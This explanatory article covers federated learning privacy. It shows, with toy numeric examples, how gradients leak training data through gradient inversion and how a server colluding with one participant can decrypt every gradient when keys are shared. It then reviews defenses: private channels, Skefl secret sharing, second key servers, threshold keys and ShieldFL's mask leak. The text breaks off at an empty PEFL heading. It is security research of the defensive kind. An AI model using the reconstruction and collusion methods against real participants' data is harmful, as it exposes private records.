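# Collusion attacks in federated learning when participants share one encryption key, and how per-participant keys resist them

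## What does encryption protect in federated learning, and who holds the keys?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Hospitals, banks or phones each train the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. These changes can reveal the records they came from, so many systems encrypt the changes with a scheme that lets the server add up the encrypted numbers but not read them.

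Somebody still has to decrypt the total, and the strength of the protection depends on who holds the key. In the simplest arrangement, all participants share one secret key, so a server that obtains it from any one of them can read every participant's contribution. Cryptographers call such cooperation collusion and have developed several designs that resist it by giving each participant a different secret.

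### One round of training

The parties that own the data are the participants; research papers also call them clients, users or workers. The server, or aggregator, coordinates them. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects the participants for the round.
2. It sends them the current model, which is in essence a long list of adjustable numbers.
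3. Each participant trains the model on its own data, nudging those numbers so that the model makes smaller errors on them.
4. Each participant sends the outcome back to the server.
5. The server combines what it has received, usually by averaging, and updates the model.

The next round starts from the updated model, and the process repeats until further rounds bring no improvement.

In step 4, participants send gradients. Strictly speaking, a gradient lists how steeply the model's error rises or falls as each adjustable number changes, computed on one batch of examples. Participants send exactly this in the variant called FedSGD. In FedAvg, which is more common in practice, each participant takes several training steps on its own and sends the overall change. Writers often use "gradient" for both. The sum or average of all participants' gradients in a round is the aggregate.

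The server needs only the aggregate to update the model, but in the basic protocol it receives every gradient separately. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, identify the server as the main privacy risk because no other party sees all the individual contributions.

### Why a gradient is private

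Gradients can leak the data they were computed from, although for some time it seemed protection enough that raw data never left their owners. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an earlier system, in which participants shared gradients instead of raw data, could leak the data to its server. In their simplest example, which has one artificial neuron, a single division recovers an input value.

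A neuron multiplies each input value x_k by a weight w_k, adds up the products together with a constant b called the bias, and passes the sum z through a function f. Call the output h and the correct answer y, and measure the error as (h − y)². The chain rule of calculus then gives the gradient:

- for the weight w_k: 2(h − y) · f′(z) · x_k
- for the bias b: 2(h − y) · f′(z)

The two expressions differ only in the factor x_k, so dividing a weight's gradient by the bias gradient gives the exact input value. The server can do this without knowing the correct answer or the neuron's output. The division fails only when the bias gradient is zero, which happens if the neuron already gives the right answer or if f is flat at that point.

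For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 1, and f leaves its input unchanged, so f′ = 1. A participant trains it on the record (4, 2), whose correct answer is 3. The output is 0.5·4 − 1·2 + 1 = 1, and the common factor in the gradients is 2(1 − 3) = −4. The participant sends gradients of −16 and −8 for the weights and −4 for the bias. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the whole record, (4, 2).

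Participants normally train on batches of several records, and the gradients of those records are added together. Suppose the batch also contains the record (1, 5), with a correct answer of −2.5. Its common factor is −2, so it contributes −2 and −10 for the weights and −2 for the bias. The totals are then −18, −18 and −6, and dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (3, 3), a blend that matches neither record. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for images. Division recovers the exact image if only one image activates a neuron, and otherwise returns a mixture of all the images that activated it.

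Attackers have a second method that does not depend on isolating a record. They start from random data, compute the gradient that these data would produce, and adjust the data step by step until that gradient resembles the one they observed. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, write the task as minimising

‖g(x, y) − g(x₀, y₀)‖ + α·R(x, y),

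where x₀ and y₀ are the true data and label, x and y the attacker's guess, g the gradient each pair produces, and R a penalty on implausible guesses, such as images full of speckle. The attacker must know the current model in order to compute g. The server does, because it sent the model out. Gu and colleagues also consider an eavesdropper who intercepts the gradients on their way. The literature calls both methods gradient inversion.

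### How much can an attacker rebuild today?

How well an attacker can reconstruct images from gradients depends heavily on the model and the batch size. Guo and colleagues tested several families of attack, mostly on ResNet-18, an image classifier of moderate size. Gradient matching needed the fewest special conditions, and they judged it the most practical attack, but its reconstructions were poor. They got worse with larger batches, higher resolution, a better-trained model and more images of the same class in the batch. Network depth made more difference than batch size, since reconstructions from the deeper ResNet-50 with one image were worse than those from ResNet-18 with 64. Guo and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of batch size times image size. The proof assumes a convex problem, but matching a neural network's gradients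 is generally not convex, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the bound.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker nearly every advantage and still mostly saw it fail. They let it know the correct label, switched off the random dropping of neurons that training often uses, chose images likely to be vulnerable and set the batch size to one. They scored the reconstructions by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, gave these results:

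| Model | Batch size | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 0.343 | Weak traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | 0.338 | Weak traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |
| Swin-T | 2 | 0.108 | Almost entirely noise |

The scores separate the models only roughly, because SSIM also rises when the overall colour is right, and Valadi and colleagues also inspected the images visually. They tested a single target image in each setting. An older design, a variant of ResNet-18 trained on batches of 16 small images, did leak recognisable content, and Valadi and colleagues warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the designs that leaked.

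Their study left out attacks by division because these typically require a server that tampers with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) have since weakened that premise. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, they recovered large batches with a server that follows the protocol and only looks at what it receives. Their method exploits neurons whose output is zero for most inputs. When only one record in the batch activates a neuron, division returns that record exactly. The server then uses its own copy of the model to compute the record's contribution to the rest of the gradient and subtracts it, which can expose further records. In the example above, a server that had learned (4, 2) from another neuron could subtract −16, −8 and −4 from the totals. This leaves −2, −10 and −2, and division yields the second record, (1, 5).

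On a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, this procedure recovered 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet pictures, 94.7% of a batch of 128 and 17.5% of a batch of 256. It recovered all the smartphone motion sensor readings in batches of 64 and just under half of those in batches of 128. It recovered fewer handwritten digits, 48.4% at 64 and 1.7% at 128. The method as published needs a network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, and participants that send the gradient of a single batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work training by FedAvg and networks that begin with convolutions, as many image models do. Their results are compatible with those of Valadi and colleagues because the two studies attacked different kinds of network in different ways.

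Gradients expose more text than researchers once assumed. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, recovered up to 92.9% of the training text from gradients of BERT-type language models. Their attack stayed effective with random dropping of neurons switched on, a setting that earlier attacks had avoided. Larger batches also make text harder to recover. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) compares attacks on GPT-2 with short English sentences, using ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words on a scale to 100. An earlier attack, DAGER, scored 100 with 16 sentences in a batch, 86.3 with 64 and 24.2 with 128. The newer method scored 33.3 with 128. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, worked with models of up to eight billion parameters and still extracted meaningful text from batches of 128.

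Sending shorter gradients does not reliably prevent others from reconstructing the training data. Many federations fine-tune a large model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so participants send far fewer numbers. *MineGrad* (2026) reports perfect or near-perfect reconstruction of text from such gradients for four BERT and RoBERTa models. Guo and colleagues reconstructed images from LoRA gradients at low resolution but failed at high resolution.

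Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national data-protection authority concluded that the model weights each provider sent might contain sensitive information, and that gradient inversion could expose it to the other party. The providers did not extend the project. Encrypting the gradients avoids the question of how much a given model leaks, at least for single gradients.

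### Encryption that can add

Encryption turns a readable message into a ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the right key. Public-key schemes use a public key, which only encrypts and can be shared with anyone, and a matching secret key, which decrypts. Homomorphic encryption also allows computation on the ciphertexts themselves. In an additively homomorphic scheme, adding two ciphertexts produces a ciphertext of the sum of the two messages.

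That is all a server needs to combine gradients, and Phong and colleagues based their own remedy for the leak on it. Huang and colleagues list Paillier, BFV, BGV and CKKS as the schemes in use. Paillier is older and supports unlimited additions, but a large quantum computer could break it. BFV and BGV work on whole numbers, and CKKS works on decimal numbers with a small error. All three rely on a mathematical problem that researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that homomorphic encryption can multiply communication by 10 to 100 and computation by similar factors. Some designs therefore encrypt only the most revealing part of each gradient.

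A miniature version of BFV shows how a server can add numbers it cannot read. All arithmetic is modulo 1000, so only the remainder after division by 1000 counts: 1585 becomes 585, and −830 becomes 170. The secret key is a whole number s. To encrypt a message m, a participant picks a random number a and a small random error e, known as noise, and computes

(c0, c1) = (−a·s + e + 10m, a).

The term −a·s masks the message, and the scale factor of 10 keeps the message distinguishable from the noise. Whoever knows s can decrypt by computing c0 + c1·s, which cancels the mask and leaves 10m + e. Dividing by 10 and rounding then removes the noise.

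Let s = 7, and let three participants encrypt the gradients 3, 5 and 8:

| Participant | Gradient m | a | e | −7a + e + 10m | Ciphertext (c0, c1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 123 | 1 | −830 | (170, 123) |
| B | 5 | 456 | −1 | −3143 | (857, 456) |
| C | 8 | 789 | 1 | −5442 | (558, 789) |

The server adds the ciphertexts position by position and gets (585, 368). It does this without the key and learns none of the three gradients. A key holder then computes 585 + 368·7 = 3161, which is 161 modulo 1000. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 16, the sum of 3, 5 and 8.

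The last digit of 161 is the combined noise, 1 − 1 + 1. Noise accumulates with every addition, and the answer is correct only while the total noise stays between −5 and 5. The sum of the messages must also stay below 100, or it wraps around. Real schemes have the same two limits, so their designers choose parameters to fit the number of ciphertexts the server will add. BFV rounds the noise away, as the toy scheme does, while CKKS leaves it in the result and would return 16.1.

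The toy scheme is insecure because a computer can try all 1,000 possible keys in an instant. In real schemes, s, a, e and m are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and the modulus is far larger. Each coefficient of the message can carry one entry of a gradient, so a single ciphertext can hold thousands of entries. The security of these schemes comes from the noise. Anyone who knew a few messages could otherwise find the key by solving linear equations. The noise turns that task into a problem called ring learning with errors, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

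The toy scheme also differs from most deployed systems in that participants encrypt with the secret key. In a public-key version, the owner of s publishes an encryption of zero, (−a·s + e, a). Anyone can then encrypt m without knowing s by multiplying this pair by a small random factor, then adding fresh noise to both parts and 10m to the first.

### Attackers and what they should not learn

A claim that a protocol is secure means little without a description of the attacker. A semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives. For example, a semi-honest server may run gradient inversion on its records. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol. A malicious server can send out a model altered to make gradients easier to invert, and a malicious participant can submit false gradients to spoil the model. Homomorphic encryption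 alone does not prevent this last attack, because it keeps a participant's gradients confidential without verifying that they are genuine.

Collusion means two or more parties pool what they hold or have seen. Semi-honest parties can collude because they can pool records and keys afterwards without deviating from the protocol.

No protocol can hide everything from colluders, since they know their own gradients and usually the aggregate. In the example above, participant C holds 8 and sees a total of 16, so C can work out that A and B contributed 8 between them. A secure protocol should prevent C from learning that the contributions were 3 and 5, even if C and the server pool everything they have. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues state the goal for L participants: an attacker who controls up to L − 1 of them, and possibly the server, should learn nothing about the remaining gradients beyond what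 follows from the aggregate and the colluders' own inputs. This goal does not cover what the aggregate itself reveals.

Definitions also differ on who should receive the aggregate. Secure aggregation protocols, which reveal the aggregate but hide the individual gradients, began in wireless sensor networks. There, the total was meant for the server, and the sensors never saw it. In federated learning, the participants need the aggregate to continue training. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues therefore let the server learn it only where necessary, for instance at the end of training. This choice affects who holds the keys, because anyone who reads the aggregate must either hold a decryption key or receive the result from someone who does.

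### Who holds the keys

Researchers distinguish between cross-silo and cross-device federations. In a cross-silo federation, the participants are a small number of institutions, such as hospitals or banks, with powerful computers that are always available. A cross-device federation consists of many phones or other small devices that come and go, have little spare computing power, and may each take part in only one round. Hospitals know one another and can sign agreements before training starts, so it is reasonable to assume that they will be semi-honest. An operator that recruits millions of phones knows much less about who owns them. Homomorphic encryption has so far been used mainly by institutions, which have the computing power it requires.

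The simplest way to deploy homomorphic encryption in federated learning is to give all participants the same pair of keys. In the procedure Morona-Mínguez and colleagues describe, the participants generate the pair together before training, and each keeps a full copy of the secret key. In every round, they encrypt their gradients with the public key and send the ciphertexts to the server over private channels, so that no participant sees another's ciphertext. The server adds the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted aggregate, which each participant decrypts. The server never holds the secret key, so if it needs the result, a participant decrypts the aggregate and sends it.

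This arrangement meets the goal under three conditions. First, the channels must be private, because every participant can decrypt any ciphertext it intercepts. Second, the server must not learn the decrypted aggregate, because decrypted results can leak information about the secret key. If participants do send the aggregate to the server, they need an encryption scheme with extra safeguards against such leaks. Third, the server must not collude with any participant, because the server stores everyone's ciphertexts and every participant holds the key that decrypts them.

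## How can a server and one participant read everyone's gradients when the key is shared?

If the server and one participant cooperate, they can decrypt each gradient separately instead of only the total. They don't have to break the encryption, because the server has the ciphertexts and the participant has the key. The system that Phong and colleagues published in 2017 has this problem. Its security proof is sound but does not cover this case.

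### A provably secure system with a shared key

In that system, all participants share the secret key, and the server stores the model itself in encrypted form. To take a training step, a participant downloads the encrypted weights W, decrypts them and computes a gradient G on its own data. It multiplies the gradient by −α, where α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. It then encrypts the result and uploads it, and the server adds this ciphertext to the stored one:

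Enc(W) + Enc(−α·G) = Enc(W − α·G).

The sum is an encryption of the updated weights, so the server updates the model without seeing the weights or the gradient. The server adds each contribution as it arrives instead of waiting for a full round, so participants can work at their own pace.

Every participant could decrypt every upload, so Phong and colleagues gave each participant a separate channel to the server. TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also encrypts web traffic, protects these channels with different keys for each connection. A participant who taps another participant's channel sees only data encrypted under a TLS key they don't have. The server removes the TLS layer on arrival and is left with the homomorphic ciphertext.

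Phong and colleagues proved that an honest-but-curious server learns nothing about the participants' data if the encryption scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. Cryptographers define this property through a game in which the attacker has the public key and can encrypt any message. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which one it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time.

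The attacker in this game never holds the secret key, so the game matches the server's position only while the server has just the ciphertexts and the public key. The theorem assumes that participants are honest, which here must include keeping the secret key from the server. If one participant gives the server that key, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, so it guarantees nothing about what the server can learn.

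### The attack

Boer and Kramer (2020) point out in *Secure Sum Outperforms Homomorphic Encryption in (Current) Collaborative Deep Learning* that, in this system, a curious server and any one participant can together decrypt all the other participants' updates.

The miniature encryption scheme from the previous section shows how little work this takes. Participant B encrypted the gradient 5 and sent the server the ciphertext (857, 456). The server cannot read it, but participant C knows the secret key, s = 7. Together they compute

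857 + 456·7 = 4049,

which is 49 modulo 1000. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 5, which is B's gradient. The same calculation on A's ciphertext, (170, 123), gives 1031, then 31, then 3. C was entitled to learn only that A and B contributed 8 between them, and now C and the server know both numbers. They can then apply gradient inversion to each gradient, with whatever success the model and batch size allow.

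*Skefl* (Zhao, 2022) describes two versions of this attack. In the first, the participant gives the key to the server, which already has everyone's ciphertexts. In the second, the server forwards another participant's ciphertext to the colluding participant, who decrypts it. Forbidding participants to disclose the key would not prevent the second version, because the server never receives the key.

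A second route uses successive versions of the model. Phong and Phuong (2018), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission*, acknowledged that the 2017 system, of which Phong was the lead author, is weak against a server that colludes with participants. They pointed out that colluders who know the weights before and after an update can compute the gradient that caused it, because

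G = (W_old − W_new) / α.

If a weight falls from 20 to 17 and the learning rate is 0.5, the gradient was (20 − 17) / 0.5 = 6. This subtraction isolates one participant's gradient because the server adds contributions one at a time. In a federation that combines a whole round of contributions before updating the model, the subtraction would give only the aggregate gradient.

Neither route requires anyone to deviate from the protocol during training, so the other participants see nothing unusual. The colluders can also wait until the last round to obtain the key, because it decrypts every ciphertext the server has kept from earlier rounds that used the same key. Replacing the key after a suspected leak therefore protects only later gradients.

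### Who can read what?

The table below shows what different attackers can read when all participants share one key, assuming that the server adds up all the gradients of a round before returning the result and that nobody sends it the decrypted aggregate.

| Attacker | What the attacker holds | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|
| Server alone | All ciphertexts, no secret key | Only the length of each gradient |
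| Several participants, without the server | The key, their own gradients and the aggregate | The total of the other participants' gradients |
| Server and one participant | All ciphertexts and the key | Every gradient |
| Participant who taps another's channel | The key and whatever crosses the channel | That participant's gradients, unless TLS or similar encryption protects the channel |
| Outsider with a stolen key | The key | Nothing without ciphertexts; every gradient if the server cooperates |
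| Compromised authority that issued the key | The key | The same as an outsider with a stolen key |

The entries for the server alone and for participants without the server follow the analysis by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues. These entries show that a shared key still offers considerable protection against participants who collude without the server. However, if all but one of the participants collude, they can subtract their own gradients from the total and recover the last one exactly, whatever the encryption.

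TLS closes the gap in the fourth row but has no effect on the third, because it protects data only until they reach the server, and in the third row the server is colluding.

The last two rows matter because the key can leak even if everyone is honest. An honest hospital can still lose the key to an intruder or through an unprotected backup. Researchers have also recovered keys from decrypted results without an insider's help. If an outside authority generates and distributes the key pair, someone could also steal the key from that authority's computers.

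### Why do more participants make the key less safe?

Each participant holds a complete copy of the key, so one leak exposes everyone's gradients. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of leaking the key during a project, whether through dishonesty, carelessness or a break-in, and that these leaks are independent. The chance that at least one of n participants leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 participants, about 63% for 100, and above 99.99% for 1,000.

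The 1% is only an illustration, and real leaks are not independent, since participants often run the same software and a single flaw can affect them all. But adding another holder of the key cannot make it safer. Participants also cannot protect their gradients through their own security alone. Even a hospital with excellent security depends on the least secure member of the federation, which it may have had no part in choosing.

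Federated learning usually benefits from more participants, because they bring more data and hide each gradient among more others in the aggregate. With a shared key, however, each new participant could also help the server read individual gradients.

### Which systems assume that nobody colludes?

Later researchers agree about the weakness. Ma, Naas and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that participants with a shared key could decrypt one another's gradients, and that any party colluding with the server would breach the privacy of the rest. They gave this as a reason for designing a scheme in which participants have different keys. Private channels protect against curious participants, as the table shows, but not against collusion with the server. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Threats and Defenses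 in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, likewise concluded that shared-key schemes fail if the server colludes with even one participant. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues (2026) stated the same.

Several systems nevertheless use a shared key and assume there is no collusion. A well-known example is BatchCrypt, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 to make homomorphic encryption more efficient. It rounds gradients to a limited number of levels, packs many of them into one long integer and encrypts that integer with Paillier. Hosseini, Chen and Khisti write in *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) that BatchCrypt assumes users and server do not collude, which they call "a weak premise". Packing does not change who can decrypt the gradients, so BatchCrypt remains vulnerable to collusion.

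Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) made a similar assumption in *SenseCrypt*, a system that encrypts only the most revealing parameters of each update. Their main threat model assumes that participants do not give their private keys to the server or to one another. They cite BatchCrypt and FedML-HE, another system that encrypts selectively, as precedents. The assumption is harder to defend for SenseCrypt because the system targets cross-device federations, whose operators often know little about the participants. In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe a threat model with colluding participants as more realistic and propose a different way of managing the key.

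*PriVeriFL* (Wang, Polato and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of its system. In version A, all participants share one key pair, and the paper notes that a participant who colludes with the server can decrypt everyone's updates. The threat model also includes a malicious server that falsifies the aggregate, which participants in version A can detect by checking hashes and signatures. These checks do not expose collusion, because colluders can decrypt the gradients and still return a correct aggregate. Version A's privacy therefore relies on the server not obtaining the key from any participant.

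The no-collusion assumption fits poorly with the reason for encrypting gradients, which is that participants do not fully trust the server. If they share a key, they still have to trust that the server will never collude with another participant, and that no intruder will obtain both the key and the encrypted gradients.

### Can private channels and contracts be enough?

The defense with the least overhead is to keep the shared key and make collusion unlikely. Hospitals and similar institutions can sign agreements before training, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues add that legal safeguards and shared interests give these institutions more reason to follow the protocol.

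Participants who follow the protocol can still collude, so a contract would have to specifically forbid them from giving the server the key or decrypting ciphertexts that the server forwards. Since collusion leaves no trace in the protocol's messages, the other participants could enforce this clause only if they found evidence elsewhere, such as from an audit or a whistleblower.

Contracts also cannot prevent theft, and Boer and Kramer point out that partners in collaborative training can be competitors. A contract and well-guarded keys may be a reasonable basis for sharing a key among three hospitals under the same regulator. But if dozens of companies in one industry shared a key, each would be relying on many others who might have a grudge or a commercial motive.

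### Can participants send something less revealing?

Phong and Phuong kept a shared key but had participants encrypt weights instead of gradients. In the version of their system with a server, participants train one after another. Each downloads the encrypted weights, decrypts them, trains on its own data and uploads the new encrypted weights to replace the old ones. The server does no arithmetic on the ciphertexts, so the participants can use ordinary symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption.

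Phong and Phuong argue that the system withstands collusion even if only one participant is honest. After several training steps, the weights reflect a weighted sum of many gradients. Anyone trying to recover the training records from them has to solve a system of nonlinear equations that Phong and Phuong show has fewer equations than unknowns.

The colluders can still decrypt the weights from before and after the honest participant's turn, and subtracting one set from the other gives that participant's complete update for the turn. The defence thus leaves the update exposed and relies on the difficulty of recovering data from it. The colluders generally have too few equations to determine the records uniquely. However, gradient matching needs only a plausible approximation, so the participants' privacy again depends on how much a given model leaks.

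### Can participants hide the ciphertexts from the server?

Zhao's Skefl protocol also leaves the secret key with every participant but keeps the server from receiving any participant's complete ciphertext. It uses secret sharing, which splits a value into several random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal the value only when combined.

Let f be the largest number of participants who may collude with the server. The protocol requires that f be less than half of all participants. A round then proceeds as follows:

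1. Each participant encrypts its update and splits the ciphertext into f + 1 shares that add up to it.
2. It keeps one share and sends the remaining f to other participants, chosen at random.
3. Each participant adds the shares it has received to the one it kept and sends the encrypted result to the server.
4. The server adds up these results and obtains an encryption of the aggregate.

In the miniature scheme with f = 1, B could split its ciphertext (857, 456) into (300, 700) and (557, 756), which add up to (857, 456) modulo 1000. If B sends (300, 700) to C, C can use the secret key to calculate 300 + 700·7 = 5200, which is 200 modulo 1000 and decodes to 20. C learns nothing about B's gradient of 5 from this number, because B chose the share at random. Decryption gives the right answer only after someone adds the missing share.

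Zhao argues informally that colluders cannot recover an individual update because f colluding participants can receive at most f of the f + 1 shares. The paper's only theorem states that the combined shares are secure against chosen-plaintext attacks if the underlying encryption is. As in the system of Phong and colleagues, the attacker in that security definition does not have the secret key. A colluding participant in Skefl does, so the theorem does not prove the claim about collusion.

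Skefl also adds three requirements: most participants must be honest, all parties must follow the protocol, and participants must be able to send one another shares that the server cannot read. If the server relayed the shares without further protection, it would see them all.

The extra messages also add substantial traffic. Each participant sends f shares, each as large as an encrypted update. If f is close to half the number of participants, the total traffic grows with the square of the federation's size. For example, 11 participants with f = 5 would exchange 55 shares per round, and 101 participants with f = 50 would exchange 5,050. Zhao developed Skefl partly because the overhead of multi-key encryption grows with the number of participants, which he considered impractical for federations of millions of phones. But the number of shares each Skefl participant sends also grows with the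 number of participants if the protocol is to tolerate a fixed proportion of colluders. The experiments used ten participants.

### Can a second server keep the key?

Another response is to take the secret key away from the participants and give it to a second server, which Li and colleagues call the decryption and key management server in the appendix to SenseCrypt. This server generates the key pair and gives participants only the public key. The participants encrypt their updates and send them to the first server, which adds them up and passes the encrypted aggregate to the second. The second server decrypts the aggregate and distributes the new model.

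A participant who colludes with the first server now has no secret key to give it. Li and colleagues prove that the first server can collude with all but two participants in a group without learning an individual honest participant's update. If only one participant were honest, the colluders could subtract their own updates from the group's aggregate to recover that participant's update.

The proof assumes that each update is fully encrypted, but SenseCrypt leaves the less sensitive parameters unencrypted to save time. The first server can read these without colluding with anyone. The theorem can therefore apply only to the encrypted parameters, and how much the others reveal depends on how well the participants chose which ones to encrypt.

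Moving the key has the practical advantage that participants no longer have to decrypt anything. Li and colleagues found that decryption took a single participant 57 seconds per round on average and up to 86 seconds. A slow phone can delay the whole federation at this step, which a dedicated server is less likely to do.

The new assumption is that the two servers do not collude. If they do, they can combine the ciphertexts with the key and read everyone's gradients. The number of participants no longer affects the risk of the key leaking, since only one party has it, but that party becomes an attractive target. The participants also have to find an operator for the second server that is independent of the first server's operator, because two servers run by the same company offer little protection against that company.

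Tang and colleagues earlier proposed a system with two cloud servers, one to store and combine gradients and the other to convert ciphertexts so that a different key can decrypt them. Boer and Kramer report that Tang and colleagues expected the two providers not to collude because they compete with each other and maintain high security standards. These are reasons to trust the providers, but no mathematical result rules out collusion.

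The second server also increased the running time. Boer and Kramer compared published figures for one training step with ten participants and a model of 109,386 parameters. The shared-key system of Phong and colleagues took about 2.2 seconds for computing and communication combined, while the system of Tang and colleagues took about 5.6 seconds. Most of the difference came from work on the servers. The figures come from different implementations, so the size of the difference is approximate.

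In version B of PriVeriFL, Wang and colleagues replaced the shared Paillier key with threshold Paillier encryption instead of relying on a second server's independence. Decryption requires at least t participants to cooperate, so a server that colludes with t − 1 of them still cannot read an honest participant's update. A trusted certification authority still has to set up the system's parameters and issue certificates, but during training no single participant can give the server a key that decrypts everyone's updates.

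## Have other shared or reused secrets exposed gradients too?

Gradients can leak even if only the intended holders have the decryption key. Several systems divide the key or the data between two servers and hide intermediate values with random numbers called masks. Some reuse a mask or a hidden reference value, which lets an attacker cancel it by subtraction or division. In most published cases, the attacker does not need a colluding participant.

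Three of the systems below leaked gradients because their servers checked for poisoning, an attack in which malicious participants submit false gradients, as well as adding gradients together. This check requires comparing gradients with one another, which an additively homomorphic scheme cannot do on ciphertexts alone.

### ShieldFL and the common mask

In ShieldFL, which Z. Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, a trusted key centre generates one public key and one secret key. All participants encrypt with the public key. The centre splits the secret key between two servers so that neither can decrypt alone. It also splits the same secret key separately for each participant, giving one share to the participant and the other to the first server. The participant can then decrypt the aggregate with that server's help. Participants therefore hold different shares of the same secret key rather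 than independent keys.

The servers compare gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Participants scale their gradients to length 1, so the similarity is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first server treats the gradient least similar to the previous round's aggregate as the typical poisoned gradient. It then compares all the gradients with this one and gives less weight to those that resemble it.

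ShieldFL uses a form of Paillier encryption, which cannot multiply two encrypted numbers, so the second server does the multiplication on decrypted but masked numbers. Each comparison has four steps:

1. The first server adds a random mask to one encrypted gradient and the same mask to the encrypted gradient it is compared with.
2. It partially decrypts both with its key share and sends them to the second server.
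3. The second server completes the decryption, calculates the similarity of the masked gradients and returns the result in encrypted form.
4. The first server removes the effect of the mask, and the two servers together decrypt the true similarity.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, show that step 3 exposes the exact difference between two gradients to the second server, which receives both with the same mask and can subtract one from the other. The example below follows one entry of each gradient, with whole numbers for readability. The previous aggregate is 6 at this entry.

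| Participant | Gradient | Mask | Masked gradient | Masked aggregate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40 | 43 | 46 | −3 |
| B | 5 | 70 | 75 | 76 | −1 |
| C | 8 | 20 | 28 | 26 | 2 |

The second server sees only the last three columns. Although the first server chose a new mask for each participant, the second server can still work out that B's value is 2 above A's and C's is 5 above A's, because the same aggregate appears in every comparison. Once it learns any one of the values, it knows them all. For example, if it finds out that A's entry is 3, the aggregate must be 6, and B and C must have sent 5 and 8.

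The second server obtains the differences without anyone's help. If one participant told it their own gradient, it could work out everyone else's. Wu and colleagues add that the second server can also recover complete gradients by combining what leaks when gradients are compared first with the aggregate and then with the suspected poisoned gradient. They report that experiments corroborate the attack, but the leak in ShieldFL can be shown without them because the subtraction is exact.

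### Masking the result instead of the gradients

The obvious remedy is to give the two gradients in a comparison different masks. Wu and colleagues reject it because it would make the similarity wrong. If the gradients are g and h and their masks r and t, the second server calculates

(g + r)·(h + t) = g·h + g·t + r·h + r·t.

Only the first term is the similarity, and the other three come from the masks. For example, if g = (1, 0) and h = (0, 1), their similarity is 0, but with the masks (2, 3) and (1, 5), the second server gets (3, 3)·(1, 6) = 21.

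Equal masks also distort the calculation, although Wu and colleagues say it is correct only if the two masks are equal. If both gradients have the mask (2, 3), the result is (3, 3)·(2, 4) = 18, which is no closer to the correct value of 0. Whether the masks are equal or different, the first server has to subtract the extra terms they add. It chose the masks and holds both encrypted gradients, so it could in principle calculate these terms for different masks too. Different masks therefore break the calculation only if the rest of the protocol stays the same.

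Wu and colleagues propose a repair that avoids the question by masking the products instead of the gradients. They replace Paillier with a version of CKKS, which can multiply ciphertexts, and split its secret key in the same way. The first server multiplies the two encrypted gradients entry by entry, adds a fresh random number to each product and sends the results to the second server for joint decryption. The second server adds up the masked products and returns the total, and the first server subtracts its random numbers from that total.

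For the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), both products are 0.48. With the random numbers 5 and −2, the second server receives 5.48 and −1.52 and returns their sum, 3.96. The first server subtracts 3 and obtains the similarity, 0.96. The second server never receives a masked gradient, and no random number appears twice.

The repair also reduces communication. Each comparison needs two exchanges between the servers instead of four. At a comparable security level, a Paillier ciphertext needs at least 6,144 bits to hold one gradient entry, while the CKKS parameters that Wu and colleagues give work out to about 112 bits per entry.

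They prove that the repaired comparisons keep the gradients confidential from two semi-honest servers that do not collude with each other. The first server still learns a similarity score for every participant, which the proof allows. Their threat model includes curious participants who eavesdrop, but not participants who pool key shares or other information with a server. The repair closes the leak in ShieldFL but does not address the kind of collusion that defeats a shared key.

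### PEFL's reused masks

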